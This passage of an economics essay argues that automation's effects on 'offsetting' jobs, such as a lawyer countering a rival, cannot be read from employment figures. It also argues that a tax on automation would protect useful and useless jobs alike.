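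The two races can overlap. If a company dismisses a lawyer whose work only cancelled out a rival's, the country loses no useful output, but shops lose a customer just as they would if it had dismissed a nurse. A tax on automation would protect both jobs, even though society could do without the lawyer's.

Employment figures alone can't show which race is winning, because they don't distinguish offsetting jobs from others. Even if most of the jobs that disappear are offsetting, the country gains only to the extent that the people who would have held them do something more useful.
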